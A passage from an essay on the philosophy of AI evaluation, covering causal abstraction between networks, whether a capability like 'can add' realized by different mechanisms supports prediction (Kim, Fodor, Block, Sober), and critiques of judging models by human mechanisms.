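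The simplest fix is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate the activations but not bend or fold them. With linear maps, the match for the largest Pythia model roughly followed the model's performance and became nearly perfect only at the end of training. On the task with two pairs, the match got much worse in the third layer with linear maps, but not with the flexible maps.

But this repair assumes that networks store their variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies as evidence that they don't always do so, including Kantamneni and Tegmark's work on the helix. If a network stores a variable nonlinearly, a linear map may miss an algorithm that the network uses. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so they may have learned part of it too. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be, and recommend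 deciding case by case.

Another safeguard is to test the map on unfamiliar inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, the match was poor. A map that had found a variable the model uses should have continued to work. Researchers can also repeat the search on a network with random weights. If the match is just as good there, it comes from the map rather than from anything the network learned.

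To show that two networks share an algorithm, a researcher should find one algorithm that matches both, using equally restricted maps and testing them on inputs not used in the search. This might still not rule out a rival algorithm, since Méloux and colleagues found small networks that matched two algorithms.

### The standards applied to three cases

The table applies these standards to three pairs: modular-addition networks whose first layers form a disc or a torus; GPT-J and Qwen3-4B, language models with different patterns of error; and models that track shuffled objects with the associative or the parity-associative algorithm. The judgements rest on the experiments described earlier, few of which tested these standards directly.

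| Standard | Modular addition: disc and torus | Addition: GPT-J and Qwen3-4B | Shuffled objects: associative and parity-associative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answers | Same, if both are perfect | Unknown, because the tests used different sums | Same on short sequences, different on long ones |
| Same steps and pattern of difficulty | Different | Probably different | Different |
| No difference that matters to how they do the task | Different | Probably different | Different |
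| Same coarse description | Same: both combine several frequencies | Same only if "adds" is description enough | Same: both combine neighbouring moves |
| Causal abstraction with linear maps | Untested | Untested | Probably different |
| Causal abstraction with any map | Same | Same, on sums that both get right | Same |

The models that track shuffled objects are the clearest example of models using two different algorithms, because the same intervention affects the two groups differently. The two algorithms count as the same only under a description that leaves out the parity stage, or under a map flexible enough to match anything.

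For modular addition, whether the disc and the torus count as the same algorithm depends on the level of detail. Both are instances of the general template that McCracken and colleagues describe, but they differ on Pylyshyn's standard because only the disc makes nearly opposite numbers harder to add than others. A researcher has a reason to distinguish them when studying why a network needs several circles, but can treat them as one when studying how the number of circles grows with the modulus.

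The language models are harder to judge because the evidence is incomplete, but causal abstraction suggests an experiment to test the heuristic and helix accounts of GPT-J. A researcher could overwrite the helix for the sum with one from another problem. If the model has a single variable for the sum, the neurons that favour a last digit and those that favour a range of answers should all switch to the new sum. If each heuristic works from the two original numbers, many of these neurons should still favour the old sum.

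### Two kinds of autonomy

If even one of these pairs counts as two algorithms, the capability can't be identical to either of them. If it were identical to one, the capability and that algorithm would always occur together, just as anything with a mass of 1 kilogram has a mass of about 2.2 pounds (an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

McGrath and Russin call this result *ontological autonomy*. A psychological property that different mechanisms can realize is distinct from each of them, and it can appear in general explanations that a description of a single mechanism would miss. They distinguish this from *methodological autonomy*, the claim that researchers can and must study the property without studying its mechanisms. In their view, multiple realization supports only ontological autonomy.

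People on opposite sides have treated the two claims as one. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks might at best be implementations of the symbol-based processes that psychologists already described. McGrath and Russin think there would still be much to learn if this were true, because psychologists seldom specify those processes completely. For example, if a network turned out to follow rules of grammar, researchers could learn which rules it used and whether any had to be built in before training.

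Bechtel and Mundale argued instead that different brain states do not realize the same mental state. Their evidence was that studying the brain has taught psychologists a great deal about the mind. McGrath and Russin accept this evidence but reject the inference, because studying one mechanism can be informative even if others would do the same job.

Their comparison with an observer who has to work out the rules of chess separates the two claims. A coconut can serve as a pawn, so being a pawn is not the same as having a particular shape or material. The matching shapes of carved pawns can still give the observer a clue to how the pieces move, even though a row of assorted coconuts would not.

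## Whether a capability with several mechanisms supports prediction

If two mechanisms can each produce a capability, the capability is not identical to either of them. This leaves open whether knowing that a model has the capability helps predict what else it can do. Suppose a researcher tests a hundred models that can add and finds that all of them can also total a long shopping bill. The researcher will expect the same of the next model that can add, but may be mistaken if the hundred models carry digits and the next one rounds the numbers.

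Philosophers call a property *projectible* if finding a regularity in some of its instances gives reason to expect it in others. Ruth Garrett Millikan, in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, gives the example of diethyl ether. A chemist who has measured the boiling point of one pure sample knows it for all of them, and would repeat the measurement only in case the first was mistaken. Jaegwon Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, gives a contrasting example, the coins in his pockets. They may all be copper, but finding that nine are copper gives little reason to expect the tenth to be, so establishing the claim requires checking every coin.

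As with the coins, a researcher can check every case for a network that adds modulo 59, because there are only 3,481 sums. But nobody can check every ordinary sum, or every model that will exist next year, so the researcher has to project from the cases already checked.

### Money and Gresham's law

Jerry Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, defended categories whose members have little in common physically. His example is Gresham's law in economics, which holds, roughly, that bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same face value but one contains less silver, people spend that one and hoard the other.

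The law is about monetary exchanges, some of which involve strings of wampum, some dollar bills and some a signature on a cheque. Each exchange is a physical event. But a physical description of them all would be a long list joined by "or" ("wildly disjunctive", in Fodor's phrase), and would have to include every form of money people could invent as well as those they have used.

For Fodor, a *kind* is roughly a category that appears in the laws of some science. Monetary exchange is a kind in economics if Gresham's law is true. Fodor thought a list of all the physical forms monetary exchange can take was very unlikely to appear in any law of physics, just as the category of things moved to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower appears in no law. Economics therefore needs its own kinds. He expected the same of psychology, partly because automata might fit psychological descriptions without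 having neurons.

On Fodor's view, "can add" could be a legitimate category even if endlessly many mechanisms could realize it. But he assumes that the higher-level category supports generalisations, and Kim argues that it may not.

### The jade argument

Kim's example is jade, which turned out to be two minerals with different molecular structures, jadeite and nephrite. The argument has five steps.

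1. Every piece of jade is either jadeite or nephrite.
2. "Jade is green" therefore combines two claims, that jadeite is green and that nephrite is green.
3. A mineral's properties depend on its microstructure, so what holds of one of these minerals need not hold of the other.
4. Suppose that the millions of green samples on record all turn out to be jadeite. They strongly support the claim about jadeite and are no evidence for the claim about nephrite.
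5. Yet every one of them was a green piece of jade. Observing green jade is therefore not, in general, a reason to expect the next piece of jade to be green, so jade is not projectible.

Philosophers call jade a *disjunctive kind*, a category whose members share only that each is one of several unlike things. *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* (Block, 1996) illustrates the danger of generalizing from some members of such a category to the rest. In its example, 50,000 patients with arthritis have taken ibuprofen, and it helped them all. Each of these patients also belongs to the category of people with arthritis or lupus. If that category were projectible, meaning that it supported such generalizations, the records would support the claim that ibuprofen helps everyone in it, including people with lupus, even though none of the patients had lupus.

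One objection is that any good category can be split in the same way. Every emerald is either African or non-African, yet we can still generalize from some emeralds to others. Kim replies that describing a category with "or" is not a problem in itself. African emeralds resemble other emeralds in the ways that affect their colour, whereas jadeite and nephrite have different structures.

Kim then applies the argument to pain. Suppose that pain has one physical basis in humans, another in reptiles and a third in Martians. By the laws of nature, a creature is in pain exactly when it is in one of those three states. If the list of states is too mixed to be projectible, he argues, then pain is not projectible either. Functionalists might reply that pain is the more abstract property of being in *some* state that plays a certain role. But if only three states play that role, being in some such state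 is the same as being in one of those three.

The argument assumes, as most functionalists do, that regularities in the mind hold because of underlying mechanisms. Suppose that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. They do so because of how human brains are wired. Martian brains are wired differently, so Kim sees no reason to expect Martians to become anxious just because humans do.

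### A separate kind for each realizer

Kim proposes replacing pain in general with human pain, reptile pain and so on, each with its own physical explanation, rather than dismissing psychology as a pseudoscience. A theory of all pain would combine these explanations, just as a theory of jade would combine the theories of jadeite and nephrite. People could still apply the word "pain" by shared criteria, but it wouldn't refer to a single property in nature.

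For AI, this would mean replacing "can add" with narrower labels such as "adds by carrying" and "adds by rounding". Each would support firmer predictions than "can add" does, because the models it covers would work alike.

It is hard to know how finely to divide a capability by mechanism. Kim considers the objection that brains differ within a species, and that one person's brain changes with age and injury. He answers that the categories can be as narrow as necessary, and that a science of human psychology is possible only because people happen to be alike enough. Networks may be less alike. Even models that track shuffled objects by the parity-associative algorithm differed in how they paired odd and even orders. If a researcher gave each pairing its own label, few tests on one model would support a prediction about another.

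### Replies from Fodor and McClamrock

Fodor (1997), in *Special sciences: Still autonomous after all these years*, answered that jade and pain differ. As Block reports the argument, the kinds of jade form a closed list. Only jadeite and nephrite could be jade, and glass made to look and behave like jade would still be glass. The kinds of thing that could be in pain form an open list, because a silicon creature could be in pain even if none has ever existed.

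Block thinks this distinction helps Kim, and he seems right about prediction. If tests on jadeite are a poor guide to nephrite, tests on known mechanisms are no better a guide to a mechanism nobody has seen. "Can add" also covers an open list of mechanisms, since the next architecture may add in a new way.

Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, describes a second argument from the same paper. Suppose everything that has any one of several mechanisms also has some further feature. One could accept only that, or accept the stronger claim that the mechanisms all realize a single property and that whatever has this property has the feature. Fodor holds that, other things being equal, good inductive practice favours the strongest claim compatible with the evidence. Sober replies that one can always make a claim stronger by attaching something irrelevant to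 it, which is no reason to believe the addition. For capabilities, a new mechanism can refute the stronger claim but not the weaker one.

Ron McClamrock's *Emergence Unscathed* (1993) attacks a different part of Kim's case. Kim also argues that science sorts things by their causal powers, and that each instance of pain has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realizes it. Pains with different physical bases must therefore belong to different kinds. McClamrock points out that this is ambiguous. Some scientific classifications do separate pains by their physical basis, but Kim's conclusion requires that every causal classification does so, which is false. Astronomers who calculate orbits, for example, group bodies by mass, position and motion, and ignore what they are made of and whether anything lives on them.

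This reply succeeds against the general argument. Jade may be a bad example, and McClamrock is willing to concede it to reductionists. But even if some abstract categories support predictions, a particular one may not. A planet's mass and motion are enough to calculate its orbit, so its chemistry makes no difference. To defend "can add" in the same way, a researcher would have to find something all the models share that is enough to predict the behaviour in question.

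Modular addition comes closest to being a capability that supports prediction despite having several mechanisms. The template of approximate cosets gives a prediction of how the number of frequencies a network needs grows with the modulus, and the prediction is the same whether the first layer forms a disc or a torus. But knowing only that the networks can add would not be enough to make this prediction, which comes from the template.

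Another defence uses the subset view, on which the causal powers of a higher-level property are some of the powers of each of its realizers. A disjunctive property can then be genuine if its realizers have enough powers in common. The carrying network and the rounding network both turn 47 + 38 into 85, so one power they share is producing the right total. *The Subset View of Realization* criticises this approach and names Clapp among its defenders.

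Predictions about the shared powers hold for every realizer, but only because a mechanism must have those powers to be in the category. An evaluator can't learn from the view how far the overlap extends. To find out whether it includes five-digit sums, the evaluator would have to test each mechanism or understand how it works.

### Which regularities survive

Block's own reply makes projectibility a matter of degree. He first observes that laws of nature limit how something that does a certain job can be built. Teacups can think in Disney films, but a real thinker needs more structure than a teacup has. Natural selection, learning and deliberate design then push different systems towards similar solutions. For example, eyes have evolved more than once, and they all need some transparent material to let in light.

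Block therefore separates two sorts of regularity. Some exist because selection, learning or design produced them within these limits. His best example is the psychologist Roger Shepard's finding about generalisation. The probability that a creature treats a new stimulus like an old one falls exponentially with the distance between the two in a psychological space. Shepard found this pattern in data on pigeons seeing colours and people hearing Morse code, and showed that a good engineer would build it in. Block would expect it even in an all-purpose artificial intelligence.

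Other regularities depend on a particular realizer. In the Second World War, sinus pressure made pilots in unpressurised aircraft feel pain from old dental work done without local anaesthetic. Nobody should expect the same of a Martian whose pain has a different physical basis.

Block concludes that the question of whether pain is a kind has no single answer, because a category can support one sort of prediction much better than another. He would even expect findings about jadeite to carry over a little to nephrite, since there must be some limits on how to make a stone that looks like jade. He concedes that nobody knows how strict such limits are for minds, so nobody knows how wrong Kim is.

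Training rewards language models for correct answers on familiar sums, so we should expect any trained model to get them right. It doesn't reward GPT-J's habit of being off by exactly 10, so there is less reason to expect that habit in another model. Qwen3-4B shows no sign of it, and its mistakes cluster where a carry is nearly due. An evaluator who has tested one of these models could reasonably expect the other to be accurate on familiar sums, but not to show the same pattern of errors.

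### Clusters and common histories

Molina Marchese (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and Disjunction for the Special Sciences*, tries to defend disjunctive properties by changing what counts as a natural kind. The proposal draws on Richard Boyd's idea of a *homeostatic property cluster*, a set of traits that tend to occur together because some make others more likely or because an underlying process maintains them. A member can lack some of the traits, as a Manx cat is still a cat without a tail. Molina Marchese argues that a varied set of realizers can be a genuine kind if it forms such a cluster.

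The defence works only where some process holds the cluster together. Millikan explains that jade has no such process, because jadeite and nephrite are green and hard for different reasons. Cats do have one, since they inherit their common traits, and Millikan calls such categories *historical kinds*. Generalisations about historical kinds have exceptions, but there is a reason they mostly hold.

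She is much less hopeful about categories whose members share only a functional definition. She argues that if psychological terms name such categories, then human, ape, Martian and robot psychology are separate sciences. By the same reasoning, "language models that can add" is a better category than "systems that can add", because many language models have learned from overlapping text, and some from one another's outputs. A pocket calculator and a small network trained only on modular addition don't share that history.

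### A forecast for two mechanisms

Sober doubts that there is anything wrong with disjunctions. The law that water boils above 100°C at a certain pressure covers 101°C, 102°C and so on, and nobody objects to it. He grants that water boils by the same process at each of those temperatures, whereas different realizers may work differently, but he doesn't see why this difference should disqualify a law. Biologists also build successful models around fitness, which has a different physical basis in different organisms.

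His example of a probabilistic higher-level regularity is more useful for forecasting. Suppose that cigarette smoke always contains one of two cancer-causing ingredients, and that one is more dangerous than the other. The overall risk for smokers is then the average of the two risks, weighted by the share of smokers who inhale each ingredient.

The same formula applies to models. Let a share *π* of the models with some capability use mechanism A, and let the rest use mechanism B. If A is right on a fraction *a* of some class of items and B on a fraction *b*, the average accuracy is

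$$\text{accuracy} = \pi a + (1-\pi)\,b.$$

Suppose 70% of models that can add use mechanism A and 30% use mechanism B. The accuracies in the table are invented. "Strange" items might be sums written out in words.

| Items | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B | Average with 70% A | Average with 20% A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Longer | 90% | 40% | 75% | 50% |
| Strange | 30% | 80% | 45% | 70% |

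An evaluator who has tested some of these models can expect the next one to score 98% on familiar items, even without knowing which mechanism it uses.

On longer items, seven models in ten get 90% and the other three get 40%. A forecast of 75% is therefore good for the average of a large random sample but wrong for every individual model, and it would badly mislead a company that intends to use a single model.

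Now suppose that a new family of models becomes popular and most of its members use B, so that only 20% of all models use A. The 75% forecast for longer items is now 25 points too high, and the 45% forecast for strange items is 25 points too low. Scores on familiar items stay the same, so they can't be used to detect the change. The mix of mechanisms can change while each one works exactly as before. This is why, as Sober notes, such an average probably isn't a law if a law has to hold at all times.

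A new mechanism is a still bigger problem for prediction, and an open list of realizers leaves room for one. If half of all models used a mechanism C that was right on only 10% of longer items, and the other half kept the original 70/30 mix of A and B, the average would fall to 42.5%. Nobody could have predicted that figure from data about A and B alone.

The calculation also shows that Kim's jade example depends on an unusual sample, since his collectors happened to pick up only jadeite. If an evaluator draws ten models at random from the original mix, the chance that all ten use A is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so a random sample would normally show that the models differ on longer items. But evaluators seldom have a random sample. Ten models that a developer has built from one base model may all have inherited the same mechanism, and testing all ten would then provide little more evidence than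 testing one.

An evaluator who can test the model in question has an easier option, which is to use its answers to a few longer items to infer its mechanism. If the model gets three longer items wrong in a row, and its errors are independent once the mechanism is fixed, the probability that it uses A drops from 70% to about 1%. The forecast for the next longer item falls from 75% to 41%, close to B's own figure. The evaluator is then applying Kim's fallback by predicting from the narrower label. This doesn't require looking inside the model, but the evaluator does need to know that there are two mechanisms and how each performs.

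### When a mixed label still projects

How far a forecast misses after the mix changes depends on two quantities. If the share of models using A goes from *π* to *π*′, then

$$\text{old forecast} - \text{new average} = (\pi - \pi')(a - b).$$

For longer items, the error is the change in the mix of mechanisms (0.5) times the difference in their accuracy (0.5), or 25 points. The error is zero if either factor is zero. The label therefore supports prediction, at least on average, if the mix is stable or if both mechanisms are about equally accurate on the items in question. The simplest way to keep the accuracies close is to use the label only for a narrow range of items. A common cause, such as shared data and similar training, can help keep both factors small. It can also provide a reason to expect the agreement to continue, which the jade collectors did not have.

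The 100 copies of BERT had about as much in common as separately trained models can have. Their scores on familiar sentence pairs were nearly equal, so one copy's score predicted another's. One copy's failure on the misleading passive sentences also predicted failure in the others. But a copy's score on sentences with subject and object swapped did not predict another's, because the training examples did little to determine how a copy should treat those sentences.

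Shared data can even let us predict one model's mistakes from those of others. Language models from different developers often choose the same wrong option, perhaps partly because they learned from similar text. Whatever the cause, if ten models have chosen the same wrong answer, that answer is a sensible guess for an eleventh, even if we know nothing about the eleventh model's mechanism.

But a common cause can make two models resemble each other without giving both the capability. The LSTM and the transformer trained on the same text both had waves of period 10, but only the transformer had a readable last digit. Inferring from the transformer that the LSTM had one too would have been the kind of mistake Kim warns about.

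How stable a mix of algorithms is depends on the training recipe. Among models that track shuffled objects, pretraining on text made little difference to the mix in GPT-2 but reversed the majority in Pythia. A forecast of performance on longer sequences, based on pretrained models, could therefore have held for GPT-2 models trained from scratch but would have been too optimistic for their Pythia counterparts. Human populations can shift in the same way. If a school began teaching pupils to convert mixed numbers to improper fractions instead of borrowing, old data on which fraction problems are hard would be less useful for predicting what the next class finds hard.

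A narrow range of use is the easiest condition for an evaluator to control. For people and convolutional networks classifying images, and for the six versions of a speech recogniser, the capability label was a safe basis for prediction only for familiar inputs.

But the evaluator has to fix the range before seeing the results. Defining the range as "wherever the mechanisms agree" makes the label true by definition and useless for prediction. The range should be defined by something anyone can check in advance, such as the number of digits or the wording of the prompt. Knowing the mechanism can help the evaluator choose the boundary. For example, GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100, so "adds numbers below 100" is a better label for it than "adds small numbers".

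## Denying AI a capability because its mechanism is not human

Knowing how a model works can help an evaluator decide which tasks a capability label should cover. Some critics go further and withhold the label because the mechanism isn't human. They would say a network can't really add if it gets its sums right by rounding rather than by carrying digits, as people do.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, use the term *mechanistic chauvinism* for treating any substantive difference from the human strategy as evidence that a model's solution lacks generality, even if the model does at least as well as the average person. Their example is a model that has learned a general algorithm for addition, but not the one people use. They argue that it is competent because its method works reliably on new sums. A model that had only memorised a table of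 sums would not be competent, because it could not answer a sum missing from the table. So they also judge a model partly by its mechanism, but they check whether the mechanism is general rather than whether it resembles the human one.

The chauvinist also has to say which human method a model should match. The children Robert Siegler questioned used several methods for simple sums, and pupils subtract fractions in at least two ways.

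Human cognition is the only undisputed case of thinking with language. Millière and Rathkopf accept it as a place to start looking, but not as a condition that every system must meet. They point out that if an ability were defined partly by the material that carries it out, no silicon computer could have it and no experiment would be relevant. This is a reply to critics who require neurons, but not to those who require the human algorithm, since a computer could in principle run that algorithm. The reply to them has to be that a different algorithm can be just as general.

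### Failures with incidental causes

Mechanistic chauvinism leads people to discount a model's successes. Millière and Rathkopf describe a separate bias, *auxiliary oversight*, which leads people to assume that a model lacks an ability whenever it fails. The failure may instead have an incidental cause, as when a student who knows the material panics in an exam. Millière and Rathkopf discuss three such causes in language models.

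A model can do badly on a test because the test makes a demand unrelated to the ability being tested. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested whether models prefer "Every child has studied" to "Every child have studied". Models often did worse when asked which sentence was better than when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave the two sentences. The question required models to judge grammar as well as be sensitive to it.

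Another cause is too little computation. One experimental model can repeat its internal processing before it answers. It had to complete a sentence by naming what was "too big" when someone tried to put glow sticks in jars but needed larger jars. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", but after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

The last is interference from another mechanism. Partway through training, a network learning modular addition may already contain a general procedure while its memorised answers still cause errors on new sums.

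Someone defending a model could use such explanations to excuse any failure. Models that had solved puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version also requires counting, which the models did badly without a software tool. Millière and Rathkopf count a failure as incidental if its cause lies outside the parts of the model that explain its successes. Under this criterion the dispute is empirical, but settling it requires finding those parts first.

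### Idealised human standards

Overestimating people can also lead to unfair judgments of machines. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, uses the term *anthropofabulation* for combining a human-centred definition of a mental ability with an exaggerated view of how well people perform. Unlike mechanistic chauvinism, which concerns the process a system uses, anthropofabulation concerns the standard the system has to reach.

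Critics often object that neural networks need millions of pictures to learn what a child learns from one object. Buckner replies that they undercount the child's examples. Human vision takes in roughly ten to twelve images a second, so ten minutes with a new toy provides at least 6,000 views. The brain also replays and recombines memories during sleep, so he concludes that those ten minutes might count as tens of thousands of examples.

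Test conditions can favour people too. In some comparisons with chimpanzees, the children sat on a caregiver's lap, while the chimpanzees faced strangers from behind Plexiglas. Millière and Rathkopf describe a similar mismatch in a study of complex nested sentences. People did better than language models, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

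Buckner is also suspicious of the words "real" and "genuine", which he thinks critics use as honorifics. Some critics have held that "real" learning requires being able to formally demonstrate what one has learned. By that standard, children don't really learn to walk. Likewise, the claim that a network "can't really add" is empty unless the critic can say what a system that really added would do differently.

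### Chauvinism and liberalism

The charge of chauvinism comes from the debate about multiple realization. Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) calls a theory chauvinist if it withholds mental properties from systems that have them. According to functionalists, the theory that pain is a brain state makes this mistake, because it denies pain to creatures without brains. The opposite mistake, which Block called *liberalism*, is ascribing mental properties to systems that lack them.

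Block argued that functionalism must either attribute minds to systems that lack them or deny minds to beings that have them. He imagined a body that looks like yours but has a hollow head full of little men, each with one simple task. For instance, when a card on the wall reads "G" and a certain light comes on, one man presses a button and changes the card to "M". Together the men carry out a table that describes your mind, so functionalism implies that the whole system has your mental states. Block found this hard to believe. A functionalist could exclude the system by requiring the inner workings that scientific psychology finds in people, but that would also exclude any Martian whose psychology differed from ours.

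A definition of a capability can also be too broad or too narrow. If "can add" means only producing correct totals on a test, it covers a machine that copies its answers from another machine. If it means carrying digits as people do on paper, it excludes the rounding network, however reliable it is.

### Equal results from unlike processes

Critics who stress mechanisms have better arguments than prejudice. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, imagine two mantelpiece clocks that look the same and show the same time, but one contains clockwork and the other a microchip. Anyone who opened one clock and inferred from it how the other works would be wrong.

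They think researchers make this mistake, which logicians call affirming the consequent, when they see that a network's output matches human data and infer that the network does what people do. A network that worked as people do should produce matching output, but a network with a different mechanism could produce it too.

Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) apply the argument to language in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, a reply to Steven Piantadosi's claim that language models refute Noam Chomsky's approach to linguistics. They point out that two students can pass the same exam even if one understood the material and the other cheated. Similarly, birds and jets both fly, but it doesn't follow that birds burn jet fuel.

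Kodner and colleagues also give evidence that people and language models differ. Children encounter at most about ten million words a year, while OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, about 30,000 years of input at that rate. Buckner's way of counting doesn't remove this gap, because he leaves language aside. Their errors differ too. Children often say "feeled" for "felt", but very rarely invent an irregular form, such as "wang" by analogy with "sang". Over four decades, researchers have repeatedly found that even highly accurate neural networks trained on such verbs fail to reproduce this imbalance.

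The most extreme example is a machine that Ned Block described in 1981. It holds a conversation by looking up prewritten replies in an enormous table. If the table has a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length, no question within that length could expose the machine. Block considered the machine completely unintelligent, and concluded in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it.

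In the same paper, Block argues that a mechanism can disqualify a system, but not simply by being different from ours. He imagines Martians who behave just as people do, trade with us and write for our journals. Psychologists then discover that Martian and human minds work differently. For instance, one might draw inferences directly from English sentences while the other first translates them into a logical language. Block calls it "crude human chauvinism" to conclude from this that the Martians are not intelligent.

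### Three different claims

People who say a model doesn't add, see or reason as we do may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Not enough to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the capability | Failures under fair conditions on tasks the label covers, or a shortcut that is bound to fail on some of them | A method that differs from the human one |
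| The model has the capability by another mechanism | Reliable success on those tasks, together with interventions or errors that point to a different procedure | Success alone |
| The model is a poor model of human cognition | Differences from people in errors, learning or intermediate steps | High or low accuracy alone |

Guest and Martin's clock comparison supports only the claim about human cognition. A digital clock's microchip reveals little about how clockwork works, but the digital clock still tells the time, and Guest and Martin agree that one can learn the time from either clock. Likewise, the evidence about "feeled" and "wang" suggests that a network is a poor model of a child, but not that it can't form the past tense. A model can also become more like people while becoming less accurate, as OpenCLIP did when researchers blurred its images.

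Kodner and colleagues have another argument, based on the widely used grammar test BLiMP, that does bear on whether models have a capability. Some of BLiMP's sentences are meant to show whether a model can match a verb to a distant subject. But the subject is right next to the verb in two thirds of these sentences, and it is the first noun in all of them. A model that always matched the verb to the first noun would get a perfect score on them. It would also choose "sleep" in "Near the windows, the cat sleeps", so it would lack the capability that the test is supposed to measure. A high score therefore can't rule out this shortcut, though the argument doesn't show that any model uses it.

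### When a mechanism counts against a capability

A middle view is that a mechanism counts against attributing a capability only if it gives us reason to expect failures on the tasks the label covers. This explains the objection to the cheating student, because copying stops working when the neighbour is away, while a student who knows the material should still pass. Both students are human, so the objection does not depend on the method being non-human.

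The view also applies to a program by Joseph Weizenbaum, discussed by Block, that imitates a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning stock questions about them. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private. Anyone who knows how it works can predict that it will fail when a reply depends on the meaning of a whole sentence, so its mechanism is evidence that it can't hold a conversation.

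Knowing the mechanism helps an evaluator decide which sums to test when there are too many to test them all. For addition modulo 59, an evaluator can find any failures by testing every sum, without knowing the mechanism. But there are 10²⁰ ways to pair two numbers of up to ten digits, and checking a billion pairs a second would take more than 3,000 years. If the expected failures don't appear, the account of the mechanism was probably incomplete, and it no longer counts against the capability.

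A table that lists every sum modulo 59 is a harder case. It never fails, so on the middle view it can add modulo 59. Millière and Rathkopf's objection to tables doesn't apply, because no sum is missing. This seems acceptable if the label is narrow. A child who has memorised the products up to 12 × 12 reliably knows those products, but we wouldn't say that the child can multiply, because that label covers larger numbers too. Block's machine can likewise converse sensibly up to its limit. If he is right that it isn't intelligent, intelligence takes more than reliable success, so the middle view isn't enough to determine who has it.

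The view also requires someone to specify the range, which is difficult when a label comes from a test for people. We expect a person who passes a medical licensing exam to do much more than answer exam questions. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* warns that such tests rest on assumptions that may fail for AI systems, which can memorise material or exploit shortcuts in ways that people can't. An evaluator can therefore reasonably ask for more evidence from a model than from a person with the same score. The reason is uncertainty about how the model will do on other tasks, not chauvinism.

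### Heuristic arithmetic

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, deny that language models are approximations of Block's table. They point to the small network that first memorised modular sums and then replaced the memorised answers with a compact procedure that worked for every sum. They call this *principled understanding*. Their argument doesn't depend on whether the network adds angles, as they assume, or averages positions, as later work suggests, since both are general procedures.

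But they also find that large models contain a "motley mix" of general procedures, shortcuts and memorised text, which operate in parallel. Researchers found one circuit that correctly tracks the logical form of an argument, but mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can override it. The model is then less likely to accept a valid argument about apples if the premises are absurd. On the middle view, this failure counts against the claim that the model can recognise valid arguments, because valid arguments can have absurd premises. Millière and Rathkopf could call the failure interference with a competence that the model already has. Both descriptions can be right, because a competence that other mechanisms often override doesn't produce reliable success.

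Beckmann and Queloz conclude that such a mixture deserves less trust than a mind that seeks a few unifying principles, as they think human minds do. They admit that people also rely heavily on shortcuts, so their contrast may idealise people in the way Buckner warns against. A mixture also isn't a defect in itself, since the modular-addition network combines several circles, most of which would be unreliable alone.

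Claude 3.5 Haiku's method for adding 36 and 59 shows how to apply the middle view to heuristics. One path roughly estimates the sum, and another finds its last digit. Combining the two gives the right answer, 95, whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. With an estimate of 89, the method would give 85, which is wrong by exactly 10, like most of GPT-J's wrong answers.

For two-digit numbers, whose sums go up to 198, the estimate can therefore be off by about 2.5% of the range and still lead to the right answer. For five-digit numbers, whose sums go up to 199,998, the margin is only 0.0025%. Unless the estimates become far more precise, these two paths would often fail on five-digit sums. The mechanism is therefore a reason to doubt that the model can add numbers of any length, but not that it can add two-digit numbers. More heuristics could let the model add longer numbers. Beckmann and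 Queloz mention a further path that determines the last two digits, which would allow the estimate to be off by almost 50.

People who do column addition in their heads also make predictable errors, because they tend to lose track of the carries when the numbers are long. We don't conclude that they can't add, because we assume they may use paper. A fair comparison would either let the model write out its steps or have people add without paper.

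Kantamneni and Tegmark tested models on adding numbers below 100. If the standard is 95% accuracy, Llama3.1-8B can add these numbers and GPT-J can't, regardless of whether they use heuristics or a helix.
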